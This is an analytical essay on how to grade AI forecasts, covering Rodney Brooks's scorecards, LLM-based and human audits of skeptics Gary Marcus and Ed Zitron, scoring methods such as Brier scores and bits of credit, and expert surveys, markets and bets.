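A reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks replied, "You are wrong," and said the reader was making the mistake of thinking "this time is different". Past technologies are a good starting point for a forecast, but they can't rule out an exception, and his own scorecard contains one. Falcon 9, a hardware product, had been flying for only about 16 years when he reported that it was launching more than three times a week. An estimate of how often such exceptions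 occur would be more useful, but the essay doesn't attempt one.

### Five forecasts for 2026 to 2035

The five forecasts that Brooks will now track began as social media posts on 26 March 2025. In the blog post that collected them, he wrote that they run only through 1 January 2036. But in the one on humanoids, he predicted that robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands "beyond 2036", and in July 2026 he promised to keep reviewing all five until January 2037. A breakthrough during 2036 could therefore lead to a dispute over when the forecasts ended.

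Brooks explained in January 2026 that these predictions are about whether things will happen in the decade, not when. Readers can still grade each one at the end of the decade, but will have little to mark right or wrong before then. Some would also be easier to judge wrong than others.

The forecast on quantum computers is one of the more gradable. Brooks expects the successful machines to be analog, meaning that engineers set them up to behave like the material or physical system they want to study. A digital quantum computer instead runs a general program in discrete steps. Its most famous use would be to break common encryption by finding the prime factors of very large numbers. The record for a real machine rose from a 4-bit number in 2001 to a 35-bit one in 2024, and the smallest keys in commercial use have 1,024 bits. Brooks estimated that the same rate of progress could take another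 500 years to get there. His own figures give an even longer wait:

(1,024 − 35) bits ÷ (31 bits / 23 years) ≈ 734 years

This is a weak argument, because better error correction could bring a sudden jump, but it does point to a clear way for the forecast to fail. A digital machine could break a 1,024-bit key before 2036. If both types find only modest uses, graders will have to argue about which were "successful".

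Brooks predicts that Waymo and Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States and that "No one else matters." That prediction would be wrong if, say, Tesla carried more passengers in driverless cars than Zoox did in 2035. He adds that the rate of human intervention will determine profitability. Outsiders can't check this claim while the companies keep that rate secret.

On neural computation, Brooks predicts that academics will explore artificial neurons very different from today's simple units, with several candidates but no clear winner by 2036. The prediction that they will explore them is nearly safe, since he wrote in January that such work had already started. The prediction of no clear winner is riskier because it would fail if leading AI companies switched to one new kind of unit, though a partial switch would be hard to grade. His humanoid forecast is also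 hard to grade because it depends on the loose terms "pathetic" and "new types of mechanical systems".

The prediction about LLMs is the hardest to grade because it combines several claims. Brooks predicts that LLMs that can explain which data led to which outputs will be "key" to deployments that aren't annoying, dangerous or stupid. He also predicts that developers will surround LLMs with mechanisms to keep them "boxed in". Most of these mechanisms haven't been invented yet, he says, and he expects companies to compete hardest over them.

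In his first review, he cited Google's Gemini, which now links to sources, as an example of explanation. A link lets a reader check a statement, but it doesn't show which training data led the model to make it. If links count as explanation, the first claim describes products that were already common. Otherwise, it requires LLMs to trace their answers back to their training data, and nothing in his review suggests that they are close to doing so.

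His other main example is programming assistants, where he sees "real progress" from boxing LLMs in. This supports the claim about surrounding mechanisms but counts against the first claim, because programmers can run and test the code without knowing which data it came from. A grader in 2036 could therefore use the same successful product to mark one half of the forecast right and the other half wrong.

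Dated versions would avoid much of this:

| Brooks's claim | A version that someone could grade |
|---|---|
| Explaining which data led to an output is key | By the end of 2030, at least three of the five most used LLM products will identify the training documents that most influenced an answer. |
| Mechanisms will keep LLMs boxed in | By the end of 2030, most US hospitals that use LLMs will require separate software to check every answer before a doctor sees it. |
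| Companies will compete hardest over those mechanisms | In 2035 the three largest LLM companies will report spending more on such mechanisms than on training models. |

Brooks might reject these figures, and the last version would work only if the companies published their spending. But readers could check the first two versions five years before the decade ends.

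## 2026: outside audits of skeptics across many claims

Brooks and Marcus both chose the predictions they grade themselves on. In March 2026 Dave Goldblatt tried to avoid this selection by having AI models go through Marcus's whole newsletter. His *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* covers 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT graded the claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Goldblatt's main conclusion was that Marcus is "more right than wrong" where there is evidence to check.

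The results differed sharply by topic. The evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations but contradicted 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble. In a Hacker News discussion copied on Frontpage, Goldblatt called Marcus's specific technical criticisms "sharp". He wrote that the evidence most strongly contradicts the claim that deep learning is hitting a wall, and that Marcus made this claim more often as the evidence against it grew.

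These percentages differ from the hit rates in Marcus's own reviews. A claim can be unresolved or have mixed evidence, so 57% supported doesn't mean 43% wrong. Many of the claims also aren't forecasts. The dataset has fields for each claim's type and time horizon. A commenter quoted the record for a 2023 claim that driver-assistance systems work only in easy conditions. It is labeled "descriptive", its horizon is blank, and its verdict of "supported" is a fact-check of a statement about 2023. Marcus could score well on hundreds of such claims by describing current chatbots accurately, even if he couldn't predict what would happen next.

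### Language models as graders

Goldblatt had Claude grade all 2,218 claims by its own judgment, and the main figures come from those verdicts. ChatGPT sorted Marcus's claims into 164 themes and compared them with documents from AI companies, which Goldblatt described as a conservative cross-check. A commenter objected that the companies' blogs were unlikely to confirm harsh criticism of the companies. That is a problem for claims about the companies' motives or prospects, but less so for technical claims. OpenAI itself, for example, reported o3's high hallucination rate.

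No human checked the verdicts, and Claude gave no sources or reasons for its own. The same commenter asked how Claude had decided that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self Driving" mislead customers and could cause deaths. Goldblatt answered that good evidence exists, including federal safety investigations, but admitted that the dataset contains none of it and that readers have only Claude's word. By contrast, the auditor who gave Marcus 3.25 out of 7 for 2024 explained each of his seven marks, so readers could argue with him and sometimes change his mind.

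Goldblatt's main defense was that the two models agreed on the large groups of claims, such as those about security flaws and the bubble, and disagreed only on "edge cases". This agreement is weaker evidence if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two graders each judge 80% of claims correctly, and every claim is either right or wrong. If their errors are independent, they'll agree on 68% of the claims, and their shared verdicts will be right 94% of the time. If their errors are identical, they'll agree on every claim but still be wrong about 20% of them. Claude and ChatGPT learned from much of the same text, so they probably share some errors. Agreement about a group of claims is also weaker evidence than agreement about each claim in it.

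A smaller experiment suggests that language models tend to disagree when a prediction is loosely worded. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, the blogger dantaylorwatt graded his own predictions alongside several models. He had predicted that OpenAI would rename ChatGPT. It didn't, and both ChatGPT and Claude gave him 0 out of 10. For a looser prediction about Meta bringing AI image and video tools to a mass audience, Gemini gave him 9 and Claude gave him 7. Gemini cited Meta's new feed of AI videos, while Claude cited the incomplete integration with Instagram. Loose wording also split human graders over Marcus's tweet, so predictions need clear wording even when models grade them.

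It is also awkward to ask LLMs to grade Marcus, whose main complaint is that LLMs are unreliable. If he is right about them, their conclusion that he is mostly right is less trustworthy. Their grades might be biased toward the companies that made them, or too generous to a critic whose views appear often in their training data. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, and having people grade some of the same claims would be the obvious way to find out.

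Goldblatt invited readers to spot-check the verdicts. One replied that he should have done so himself before publishing. This is a fair complaint, especially since a person could grade 100 randomly chosen claims in about 17 hours, at ten minutes each. That would be enough to estimate the share of claims supported to within about ten percentage points, and it would show how often the person and Claude disagreed.

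Forecasters can also use AI to grade themselves. *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* (Magnus, 2026) reviews the blogger Daniel Miessler's predictions. His own AI assistant wrote it from an archive of more than 3,000 posts and 500 newsletters, and it discloses that Miessler built the assistant and owns the blog. Using the complete archive is better than using a handpicked list. But Miessler controls the assistant and decides what to publish, so the review is closer to self-grading than to an outside audit.

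### Repeated claims and trivial claims

Reducing 2,218 claims to one percentage requires deciding how much each should count, and Goldblatt counts them equally in the main figures. A commenter who looked through the data found that many of the supported claims were vague, obvious or just opinions. One was "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", which is true but shouldn't count as much as a claim about whether the leading approach to AI will fail.

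Counting each repetition as a separate claim can also distort a critic's score. Suppose a critic writes 100 posts that each correctly mention that chatbots make things up. In one of them, he also wrongly predicts that the largest AI company will go bankrupt within a year. He is right on 100 of 101 claims, or 99%. A second critic who holds the same two views, but repeats the bankruptcy prediction in all 100 posts and mentions hallucinations only once, is right on 1%.

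Counting each theme once would give both critics 50%. If ChatGPT's 164 themes cover all the claims, they contain an average of 13 or 14 claims each, so repetition could greatly affect Marcus's results. But counting by theme hides how much a writer emphasizes each idea. Another commenter thought emphasis was the real issue, arguing that Marcus's individual criticisms are mostly correct but that he spends more time on the grand conclusions he draws from them. A third suggested tracing "chains of claims" and giving a true claim less credit when Marcus uses it to support a false one. This would come closest to grading his arguments, but someone would have to decide which claims support which others, and that is harder than grading the claims.

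Repeated claims also multiply a grader's mistakes. Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, two months before the newsletter began, and he has defended it there many times. Developments since then count heavily against the essay if "deep learning" includes reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but he has a better case if it means only making pure LLMs bigger. Claude's choice between these readings could change dozens of verdicts together, and such an error doesn't average out. Goldblatt argued that the overall pattern is informative "even if any single verdict is arguable", but this holds only if the errors are mostly unrelated.

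### How the audit compares with Marcus's own grades

Marcus rated the essay much more favorably than Goldblatt, who ranked the same family of claims lowest. Early in 2025 Marcus conceded that the essay hadn't anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports, might work. He wrote that it was "bang on" in most other respects, citing the slowing of pure LLMs and their continued trouble with reasoning and hallucination. The disagreement comes partly from the definition of deep learning and partly from which claims each man emphasized. Marcus treated the weaknesses he had listed as the essay's main content, while Goldblatt gave more weight to the title's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

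The audit also shows that a selected list can leave out a subject on which the forecaster's record is weaker. None of the 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 that Marcus graded was about a crash or falling valuations. His failed prediction about valuations was in the medium-confidence group, so it didn't lower his count of 16. Putting it there was honest, since he was less sure of it. But the newsletter has 63 claims about the bubble, more than half as many as it has about hallucinations, and a reader who saw only the 16 out of 17 wouldn't learn that he wrote about the bubble so often or that his record on it is much worse.

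Some of the bubble verdicts may be too harsh. Goldblatt's summary includes the line "The crash hasn't come", to which a commenter added "yet". In March 2026, a claim that the bubble would burst was wrong only if it had a deadline that had passed, however long Marcus had been making it. The commenter latexr asked whether Marcus had ever given a date. If Claude marked undated warnings as contradicted, the 41% is too high. AI shares also fell sharply in November, so a grader who repeated the exercise now might mark fewer claims wrong.

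One reader concluded from the data that Marcus becomes more accurate every year. Another said this was because he had learned to criticize LLMs only where nearly everyone agrees, while keeping his larger claims untestable. A simpler explanation is that recent mistakes may still be among the unresolved claims, since by March 2026 a bad forecast from 2022 had had almost four years to fail, while one from January 2026 had had only weeks. Accuracy could therefore appear to rise even if his judgment never changed.

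### Dan Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger who used to work at Google, did a more traditional audit in 2026. He audited Ed Zitron, whom he considered the most widely cited AI skeptic he had seen. Zitron runs a public relations firm, hosts a podcast, and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, according to a *Wired* profile quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026).

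Zitron doesn't seem to publish a yearly graded list, but he returns to old predictions when they bear on the news. *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis* revisits his September 2024 argument that AI companies were selling their services at a huge loss. He expected them to raise prices eventually, which would force businesses that build on their models to do the same. He says in the title that this has begun. Revisiting a prediction is useful to readers, but he doesn't have to revisit the ones that failed.

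Luu began by disclosing that he holds stakes in AI companies only through index funds and a few early-stage investments, and that he once failed a phone interview at an AI lab. He has also argued since 2015 that people underestimate how many jobs AI can take over, which gives readers a reason to check his verdicts on a skeptic. They can do this fairly easily because he linked to what Zitron said and gave figures.

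His most detailed example is a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Zitron also said that big technology companies no longer knew how to grow and were forcing AI into everything out of desperation. Luu compared this with the companies' revenue and operating profit for each calendar year:

| Company | Revenue, 2024 to 2025 | Operating profit, 2024 to 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 |
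|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion to $201 billion | $69 billion to $83 billion | 30% |
| Alphabet | $350 billion to $403 billion | $112 billion to $129 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft | $262 billion to $305 billion | $118 billion to $143 billion | 18% |

All three companies grew faster in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, so the claim that they don't know how to grow is plainly wrong. Luu conceded that someone could still say Meta is dying but hasn't died yet, since Zitron gave no date.

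Luu also graded the reasoning. Zitron had relied on outside estimates of a fall in Facebook's users, but Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. Zitron also blamed one executive for damaging Google's search engine, and Luu replied that even if this were true, Alphabet could grow through YouTube and its cloud business. Grading the reasoning is worthwhile because luck affects whether a prediction comes true, so a hit rate alone doesn't show how good a forecaster's arguments were.

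Zitron's forecast about Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, is easier to grade. He said the company was dying and would be sold cheaply, and that a price as high as $10 billion wasn't plausible. It sold in 2026 for $60 billion. He also said the bubble would pop "No later than Q2 2026". The Nasdaq set a record the following October, so he was wrong. Zitron at least gave readers a date to check, which Marcus has avoided doing for the collapse he expects.

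Zitron's longer piece on the subject, *AI Bubble 2027* in Where's Your Ed At, is more careful. It describes a bubble bursting as a series of events that could take more than a year. Zitron borrowed one investor's estimate that funding would run out in six quarters at the current rate of spending, which put the full collapse around February 2027. He also listed events that he thought had to happen first, such as a slowdown in Nvidia's growth. Readers can check each item on the list, though the date depends on spending staying at the same rate.

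### Replies from Zitron's side

Luu found wrong predictions up to November 2025. Most of the later predictions he saw were either impossible to prove wrong or not yet due. In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, a post on Pixel Envy, Nick Heer complained that *Vanity Fair* had asked Zitron only one question about his errors since 2024, and that he had brushed it off by saying he had learned a lot in two years. Zitron doesn't seem to have published a reply to Luu. In the *Vanity Fair* interview, he also said that LLMs were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry once "insane financialization" was removed. This prediction would be very hard to refute, because he can blame financialization for any revenue above that figure.

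The Hacker News user simianwords collected Zitron's failed predictions, including one from 2024 that generative AI could improve only "in a linear fashion", made shortly before reasoning models appeared. Defenders answered that nobody can time a bubble and that his predictions weren't the point of his work. Timing markets is extremely hard, but Zitron chose to name a quarter, and that difficulty doesn't explain his mistake about Cursor's price. In April 2026, The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* made the related criticism that his arguments for an imminent crash kept changing while his conclusion stayed the same.

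Tsai also quotes a more substantial defense, from a writer who argues that Zitron is right about the larger issues. This writer doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic will earn enough to pay for their commitments, because he expects customers to switch to cheaper open models. He also thinks managers push AI on their staff without understanding it, and that building too many data centers could hurt insurers and private lenders. These concerns are reasonable, and the ones about revenue and data centers may yet prove correct. The predictions that have already failed are still wrong, but someone could learn something from Zitron while ignoring his dates.

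### Who decides what counts as a prediction

Luu left out many of Zitron's false statements because they were about the present or the past. In December 2024 Zitron wrote that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Goldblatt's method would have counted both as errors, but it would also have credited Zitron for correct descriptions, such as that AI companies were losing a lot of money. Marcus is probably a better forecaster than Zitron, but readers therefore can't infer that from the two audits.

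The boundary isn't always clear, either. "Dying" describes the present, but Luu treated it as a prediction because it implies that something will happen. That seems right, since Zitron was clearly warning about the future. Another auditor might have excluded it on the same grounds as the remark about amber.

A critic and an outside auditor can each produce a misleading score without being dishonest. Suppose a critic makes 200 predictions and 120 of them, or 60%, come true. He publishes a list of the 20 he is surest of, and 18 come true. An auditor who dislikes him remembers and grades his 20 most startling predictions, and five come true. The critic scores 90% on his own list and 25% on the auditor's, though every grade is correct.

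A rule for choosing claims would help if the auditor fixed it before looking at the results. Luu did something like this in 2022 when he audited futurists, many of them optimists about technology. He took his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and examined predictions old enough to grade. All of these futurists had poor records, including Ray Kurzweil, a famous AI optimist. For comparison, Luu added a few successful forecasters from memory, and he warned that they weren't an independent sample. Since he also found that optimists had poor records, his poor opinion of Zitron's record doesn't reflect a special standard for skeptics. But he chose Zitron for being widely cited, and people may cite Zitron because he is extreme, so the result is weak evidence about skeptics in general.

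Auditors can also grade optimists and skeptics together, as *2025 in AI predictions* does. It marks one of Marcus's claims correct and marks as false an optimist's 60% forecast that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. The stated probability makes this a mild error, with a squared error of 0.36 instead of the 1 for a prediction made with certainty. Luu and Goldblatt had no stated probabilities, so they couldn't tell how confident a wrong prediction had been.

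Goldblatt's approach has one clear advantage over both kinds of handpicked list, which is that a language model can process 474 posts without skipping the dull ones or selecting only the embarrassing ones. He eventually described his dataset as useful for finding and grouping claims and tracking them over time, but not for settling whether each one is true, and called it "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict". A better audit could keep the model's collection of claims, discard everything that isn't a forecast, merge the repeats, and have people grade the rest, recording a reason and a source for every grade.

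## What a self-scored list shows beside tournaments, markets and bets

Brooks's 2018 wording is still online next to his latest grades, so a reader who thinks Waymo proved him wrong can quote it against him. He and Marcus also return to their predictions every year, admit some misses unprompted, and give reasons that others can dispute. The executives who promised driverless cars by 2021 don't seem to have published anything similar.

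This makes both men answerable for what they wrote. It is much less useful for measuring how well they forecast, because they give no probabilities, rarely record what other informed people expected, and mostly score their own predictions.

### Credit in bits

A correct prediction deserves more credit if it looked unlikely beforehand, and one way to measure this is in bits. Correctly calling one coin toss earns one bit, calling two in a row earns two, and so on. If informed people gave a prediction the probability p of coming true, a hit earns

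log₂(1/p) bits.

In January 2024, traders in one market gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of arriving that year, which left a 24% chance that it wouldn't. Correctly predicting "no GPT-5" was therefore worth about 2.1 bits. If the traders had given GPT-5 only a 5% chance, the same prediction would have been worth 0.07 bits.

| Correct prediction | Chance beforehand | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| No GPT-5 in 2024 | 24% | 2.1 bits |
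| No GPT-5 in 2024, or a disappointing one | About 49% | 1.0 bit |
| Any event that informed people thought 95% likely | 95% | 0.07 bits |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |

The second row shows the prediction Marcus actually made. Its 49% assumes traders thought any GPT-5 had a one-in-three chance of disappointing people. On that assumption, the extra way to be right halved his credit. Seventeen correct predictions at 95% each would earn 1.3 bits in total, and his high-confidence claims for 2025 may have been roughly that safe.

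The 2.3% is the probability that superforecasters gave to the Olympiad result in a 2022 tournament, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% in a year of an earlier tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). AI Forecast Ledger, which mostly tracks bold claims by optimists, marks only one of its five settled forecasts as a hit, the one that predicted the Olympiad medal. If that forecast was made at the same time as the superforecasters' forecasts, it was worth more than 70 safe hits.

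Penalizing misses also requires the forecaster's own probability. If the forecaster gave probability q to what actually happened, and the crowd gave it p, the credit is log₂(q/p), which is negative when the crowd did better. Someone who put a 90% chance on "no GPT-5" would have gained 1.9 bits, or lost 2.9 if OpenAI had released it. Against a crowd that already thought "no GPT-5" 95% likely, someone who said 99% could gain only 0.06 bits but lose 2.3. A prediction stated as flat fact counts as 100%, so the loss is infinite if it is wrong. That is far too harsh on someone who just didn't write down a number, so nobody can sensibly compute a total for Brooks or Marcus.

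Brooks's list also lacks a good baseline. There seem to have been few markets on his subjects in 2018, and the executives he compares himself with had cars and shares to sell. A simple rule can serve as the baseline instead. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The equivalent rule for Brooks's list is to answer "not yet" to every NET date. It would get the same score as he did, 22 out of 23 by his own grades, so any skill must be in his choice of events and dates.

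### Three of Brooks's predictions with probabilities

Brooks said in 2018 that he was "100% sure" of his NET dates, but he didn't say how sure he was of the BY dates. The probabilities here are invented, to show what he could have done:

| Event | Invented probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap | Squared gap for a flat yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales before 2027 | 5% | No | 0.0025 | 0 |
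| People reach orbit on a US rocket by the end of 2021 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0 |
| A second US company launches people into orbit by the end of 2022 | 60% | No | 0.36 | 1 |

The Brier score is 0.13 with these probabilities and 0.33 without them. Brooks may well have been more confident about the first company than the second, but the two BY labels look the same, so he gets no credit for knowing the difference.

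Probabilities wouldn't have settled the argument about Waymo, however, because somebody would still have had to decide whether its service counts. A 5% forecast for taxis with arbitrary pick-up points before 2032 would have given him a squared gap of 0.90 if it does and 0.0025 if it doesn't.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades studying what experts do when they turn out to be wrong. In the mid-1980s he began collecting predictions from people who analyzed politics and economics for a living. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* puts the total at about 28,000 and repeats his finding that the average expert was about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts. One group of experts did slightly better.

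In work published in 1998 and 1999, Tetlock asked experts to make predictions on subjects such as the future of the Soviet Union and of white rule in South Africa, and went back to them once the outcomes were clear. Most of those who had been wrong hadn't seriously changed their minds. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to become more authoritarian said they had been almost right, because the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said only their timing was off, or blamed a shock nobody could have foreseen.

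The experts who had been most confident used these defenses most. Those who defended themselves strongly tended to keep their original confidence, while the others lowered theirs. Tetlock also had the experts rate eight statements to measure their "need for closure", a preference for simple, settled answers. Those who scored high on it defended their failed forecasts more. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that neither American liberals nor conservatives foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, yet nearly everyone felt vindicated by them. But he cautioned that any of these defenses might be correct in a particular case. For example, the coup might really have succeeded.

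Some of the disputed grades fit these patterns. Marcus expected investors to lose their enthusiasm in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and he now predicts a collapse without giving a date, which is close to saying that only the timing was off. Brooks's grade for the popular press looks like "almost right", since he claimed a hit on much the same evidence that he had thought fell slightly short a year earlier. He also blamed an outside shock when he suggested that a conversational agent might have arrived on time without LLMs, though he still recorded a miss.

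The robotaxi dispute fits Tetlock's findings less well. His experts generally accepted that events had gone against them and then explained why this didn't matter much, whereas Brooks denies that the event has happened. Most of the arguments over Marcus's 2024 tweet were also about what his words meant, and forecasters who can choose the meaning of a prediction afterward don't need to explain away a miss.

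Both men have also passed up available defenses. Brooks refused to let anyone blame Covid, and he marked the second company's crewed flight as a miss although it came only about 17 months late. Marcus called himself "flat out wrong" about investors in 2024. Tetlock's more interesting test was whether people became less confident after a miss, but nobody can apply it here without stated probabilities.

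Optimists use the timing defense at least as readily. Todd even makes it for AI company leaders, whose forecasts he found only a little too early. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quantified its own timing error. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the rapid final phase would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, or slightly later if growth in computing power slows.

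This is a much better way to admit to bad timing, because readers can check the number and see how it changes the forecast, but it still leaves room for judgment. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, while the median over individual predictions was 84%. The group said it preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. It also reported that, on one measure, progress was at 104% of the pace in its model but only 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. Readers also complained about loose wording. One asked how the group could grade the size of the leading company's lead without naming the company, and what "frequently updated" meant.

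### Interests on every side

Nearly everybody who grades AI forecasts has something to gain. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) relays a suggestion in The Economist that marketing may partly explain the boldest claims about AI. Companies that need investors benefit when people expect fast progress. Among the skeptics, Brooks sells robots that compete with humanoids, and Marcus and Zitron write newsletters for readers who presumably like hearing that AI is overrated. People who warn that AI is dangerous get more attention when it improves quickly.

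Forecasters who grade their own predictions should at least disclose the conflict of interest, and a grader with different interests is valuable, although the conflict doesn't make any particular grade wrong. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project entered a 2025 forecasting survey although he was in charge of resolving its questions and choosing the scoring method. He explained in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he kept his name off the leaderboard for this reason. That removed his chance of public credit, but some of his colleagues were competing under their own names, so a grader from outside the group would have been better.

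### Paired predictions at 80% and 20%

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra found a simple way to make a personal list more informative. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she chose five fields and named two tasks in each. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and about 20% for the harder one. She expected to be right about four of the five in each group. In August she checked all ten with help from two AI models, and Planned Obsolescence reported these results:

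| Field | Easier task (80%) | In August | Harder task (20%) | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at the new game *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
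| Designing games | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

Cotra's provisional Brier score is 0.16 if "unclear" and "close" count as not done, but 0.22 if the mathematics paper counts as done. AI had certainly produced mathematics of the required quality, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't yet explain the work well enough to write the paper alone. So stating probabilities didn't prevent the kind of dispute that Brooks and Marcus have had.

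She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. The pairs made this easier to see. If she had listed only the harder tasks, as a skeptic might, she would have been right about at least four of the five and had little reason to think the pace of progress had surprised her.

Cotra also gave ranges for quantities, including the time horizon, which the research group METR measures by finding how long human experts take on software tasks that an AI completes half the time. She expected 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to over 100. She had relied on a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles twice a year, but during 2025 it had doubled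 every three and a half months. Starting from five hours, the horizon would reach 20 hours after a year under her rule and 54 at the faster rate. She was working at METR when she wrote the post, which she disclosed.

### Surveys and expert panels

Marcus published his 2025 list while a survey was collecting numerical forecasts from other people. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 usable responses. Epoch AI later compared the median answers with what happened. The respondents did worse on revenue than on benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by December 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

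Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for those answers is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but readers can easily see the failure.

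The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Every month the institute asks 339 experts new questions, along with superforecasters and members of the public, so it can compare the groups and see how their views change. After the launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), readers objected that the institute had reported probabilities for some scenarios without asking the experts for probabilities, and the institute changed the report.

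Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In late 2025 they expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the score is rather noisy. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a similar surprise with a stricter version of the time horizon, which requires an AI to succeed 80% of the time.

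| Forecasters | Question | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Will AI reach gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Experts in the same tournament | The same | 8.6% | Yes |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | When will AI solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems? | About 2054 | 2026 |
| Survey respondents, winter 2024–25 | What share of Americans will call technology the country's top problem at the end of 2025? | 2% | About 0.6% |
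| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | How long will the 80% time horizon be at the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

Todd reports the researchers' forecast of 2054, and had himself given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". That was a serious mistake, but it doesn't affect Marcus's score on any yearly list because he didn't include that judgment in one.

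Superforecasters with excellent records in geopolitics did worse on AI than the experts, so good methods don't guarantee good forecasts. The 2022 tournament also gives some support to Brooks's distinction between software and hardware. The forecasters who underestimated AI were too optimistic about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Those machines removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

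A yearly list can show who predicts the next year well, but a good score doesn't establish that the same person is right about 2050. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

### What markets and bets add

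A prediction market provides a dated probability to compare a prediction with and someone other than the forecaster to resolve the question, both of which a skeptic's list usually lacks. But the accuracy of its prices depends on its traders, and the play-money market on Marcus's predictions for 2029 had few. Markets also work best on narrow questions, which may miss what a critic cares about.

A bet shows only a limit on how likely each side thinks the outcome is, as with the ten-to-one stakes between Marcus and Brundage. Its main advantage may be that the opponent has a reason to argue about the wording before the result is in. But it would be hard to find an opponent for every prediction on a list, especially the safe ones.

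### A specification for a yearly list

A forecaster could combine the best parts of these methods without giving up the personal list:

1. State an event and a date, name the source that will settle the matter, and describe a near miss that won't count.
2. Give each event a probability. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock included fine distinctions on the probability scale among the habits of good forecasters, so 65% is better than "likely".
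3. Record a baseline on the day of publication. A market price is best, but a survey median or a simple trend will do.
4. Pair an easier event with a harder one, so that readers can see errors in both directions.
5. Cover the subjects the forecaster writes about most, including any where the record is poor.
6. Disclose financial interests, and appoint a judge who doesn't share them. Publish the judge's grades beside the forecaster's own.
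7. Treat any early grade as provisional. If nobody can agree on what an entry meant, drop it from the score and report how many were dropped.
8. Report the Brier score and the bits gained or lost against the baseline, as well as the hits.

One of Brooks's open predictions might look like this, again with invented probabilities:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in at least 50 of the 100 most populous US cities on 31 December 2027 |
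| What counts | No staff in the car and nobody driving it remotely, though remote advice is allowed; each city counts separately |
| Source | The companies' public service maps on that day |
| Probability | 10% |
| Baseline | No: Waymo's 15 areas in October 2026, plus about a dozen in preparation, make roughly 27 |
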